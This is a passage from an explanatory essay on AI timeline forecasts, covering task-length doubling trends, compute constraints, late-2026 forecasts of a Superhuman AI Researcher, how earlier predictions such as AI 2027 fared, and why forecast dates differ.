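Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues preferred a different measure in August, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from this factor, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and extrapolate the result. But this measure has the same weakness. 80,000 Hours reports that in surveys of Anthropic's staff, the factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. At that rate, a 20-fold speed-up would be five months away. The AI Futures Project instead estimates that AI makes coders about twice as productive today, which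 puts the 20-fold speed-up in 2028.

### If the pace changes

The doubling time may itself shrink or grow. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for n doublings is then:

T = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the wait in the top row of the table falls from 20 months to 16, and in the bottom row from 46 to 27. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 36 months, so models would be able to do tasks of any length within three years. That sounds absurd, but the idea behind it is sensible. 80,000 Hours suggests that a model able to do month-long tasks may already have the skills that year-long tasks require. Lifland and colleagues say that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

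Slower growth in compute would slow progress towards closing the gap. All leading AI chips depend on lithography machines from one company, ASML. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that, from 2029, ASML will supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

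If the doubling time doubles at the start of 2029, the earliest date in the table does not change, because models would reach 2,000 hours before the slowdown. The latest date moves from 2034 to 2039. Slower growth in compute therefore delays the later forecasts much more than the earlier ones, which widens the range.

### Forecasts from late 2026

Several forecasters brought their dates forward because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

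They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI and say it could automate all white-collar work. Their SAR forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they argue for one. If developers or governments followed their advice, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

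The update uses several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's existing model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's "research taste" (roughly, its skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
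| Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods behind these dates share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Most use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so if Anthropic is unusual or its staff exaggerate, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The February date is also uncertain because the model behind it may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the simulated futures that match it is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model might be wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they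 also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain too. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast. That is within the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. If the low end is right, there may have been no great surprise to explain.

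Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work. She did not contribute to METR's report on Anthropic or see the unredacted version.

Cotra first estimates how much faster researchers must be working. For AI to double the overall pace without faster growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that the figure today is about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

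The squaring assumes that labour has a weight of one half. With the weight of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, the range of 4 to 9 falls to 2.8 to 5.2, so the close match with the staff's own estimates results partly from that assumption. Compounding also requires the next improvement to be as easy to find, and even a tenfold increase in labour today would not show that it will be.

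80,000 Hours' October revision spreads its probabilities much more widely. It gives roughly a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, and a 30% chance that this will happen more slowly but before 2036. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including one in which AI masters well-defined tasks but not open-ended ones, and the world looks fairly normal for decades. These figures assume no major pause, and the author, Benjamin Todd, says they can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

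Todd also estimates a date from revenue, which requires no assumption about task length. Leading AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has been more than tripling each year. If that continued, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, and he thinks AI systems generating that much revenue would be close to doing most remote work. Two more years of tripling would take revenue to $90 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, so the trend has to break at some point. The forecast assumes that this will not happen before 2030.

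80,000 Hours considers Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon. It also says that all the expert groups it has reviewed have dramatically shortened their estimates in recent years, and that many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years.

None of these milestones requires an AI to found and run a company. An AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks could presumably do a founder's work, though it would still need a person to sign a lease. A SAR might not be able to do a founder's work. Many AI research experiments produce results within days, so an AI could be good enough to replace a developer's researchers and still be bad at choosing stock for a shop.

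### How earlier forecasts have done

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the SWE-bench programming problems. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that the best rating would keep rising at a constant rate, and that benchmark scores would follow an S-shaped curve as ratings rose.

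The forecast scores for January 2026 were 54% for agents running in simple software and 87% for those running in the best available software. The difference was already large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 33% in the researchers' own simple software and 62% in the best public version.

Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That was fairly close to the higher forecast, especially as Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored longer reasoning. But the benchmark was a poor measure of finished work, since maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Even an accurate forecast of the score could therefore be a poor guide to how much of the code people would accept.

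Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters as a group also overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, though its author did not think they should change their views much as a result.

In 2026 several prominent forecasts were too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. If METR's newest value is about 40 hours, the horizon had reached the upper end of her range by autumn, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

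Cotra's starting value and method were fine, but she gave too little weight to the faster pace of doubling. From a starting value of 5.3 hours, the formula gives about 17 hours after a year of doublings every seven months, and about 53 hours after a year of doublings every 3.6 months. She knew that the recent pace might be faster, but raised her estimate only slightly because of it.

Todd made a similar mistake about mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He says AI had already saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

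The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, he and his colleagues expected a SAR, which has to do much more than write code, in 2027.

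Forecasters should respond to new evidence, so these changes are not a fault in themselves. But when a median moves by more than a year within a few months, readers should treat the next median as similarly unstable. Some of the changes also come from the model rather than the forecasters' overall judgement. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the two, because the forecasters adjust the model's output themselves.

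### Three verdicts on AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to become a superhuman coder, but most of their median dates were later, so even at publication the scenario was on the fast side of what they expected.

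*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives a range of roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

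The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% even in February, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this method a worse guide.

By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That month, Naam wrote that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

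These verdicts are compatible because they concern different things, namely benchmark scores, the speed of one company's research and everyday delegated work. But the differences make it hard to judge whether *AI 2027* has been a good forecast. Someone who cares about AI research might call it too cautious, while a manager who wants to hand over a project might call it wildly optimistic. The differences also make a forecaster's good record on benchmarks weak evidence of skill at predicting AI-run companies, for which there is hardly any record.

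### Why the dates differ so much

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A person who expects a SAR in 2027 and a person who expects AI-run companies in the 2040s could both be right. People use the term AGI for anything from an AI that can do most remote work to one that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. Two forecast dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event and are based on the same policy assumptions.

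Forecasters who agree on the event can still disagree about the trend. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 but still gave a median of three years to AGI. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not begun by the autumn. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculates that AI would do a month of software work by the end of 2027 at the pace since 2024, provided the work needs little context. Starting from METR's newest value, AI would reach that level in mid-2027 at the fast pace.

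A deeper disagreement is over how well benchmark results carry over to real work. Forecasters may predict later dates because they expect slower progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress but think benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI. Epoch AI considers the second reason a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that builds training tasks for AI. Further high scores would therefore do little to bring their views closer together.

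Whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing matters more than its size. A constant 100-fold gap means a delay of just under seven doublings, or two years at the fast pace. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, the delay has no fixed length. 80,000 Hours reports that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite, which is some evidence for a constant gap. But even those tasks are much less messy than running a company.

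Events outside AI research could also change the date. 80,000 Hours lists an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan (where TSMC makes all the world's leading AI chips) and a regulatory crackdown among the things that could delay larger training runs by several years. Extrapolation cannot predict these events, and forecasters usually state a condition such as "absent a major pause", which is easy to forget when someone quotes only the year.

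The limits on compute and research staff also make some years more likely than others. 80,000 Hours expects the decisive period to be about 2028 to 2032. Progress could continue or accelerate if AI can do much of its own research by then. Otherwise, growth in compute and staff will slow, and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will fall substantially. Two forecasters who hardly disagree about what the models can do today may therefore give dates many years apart if one thinks AI will narrowly make that window and the other thinks it will narrowly miss it.
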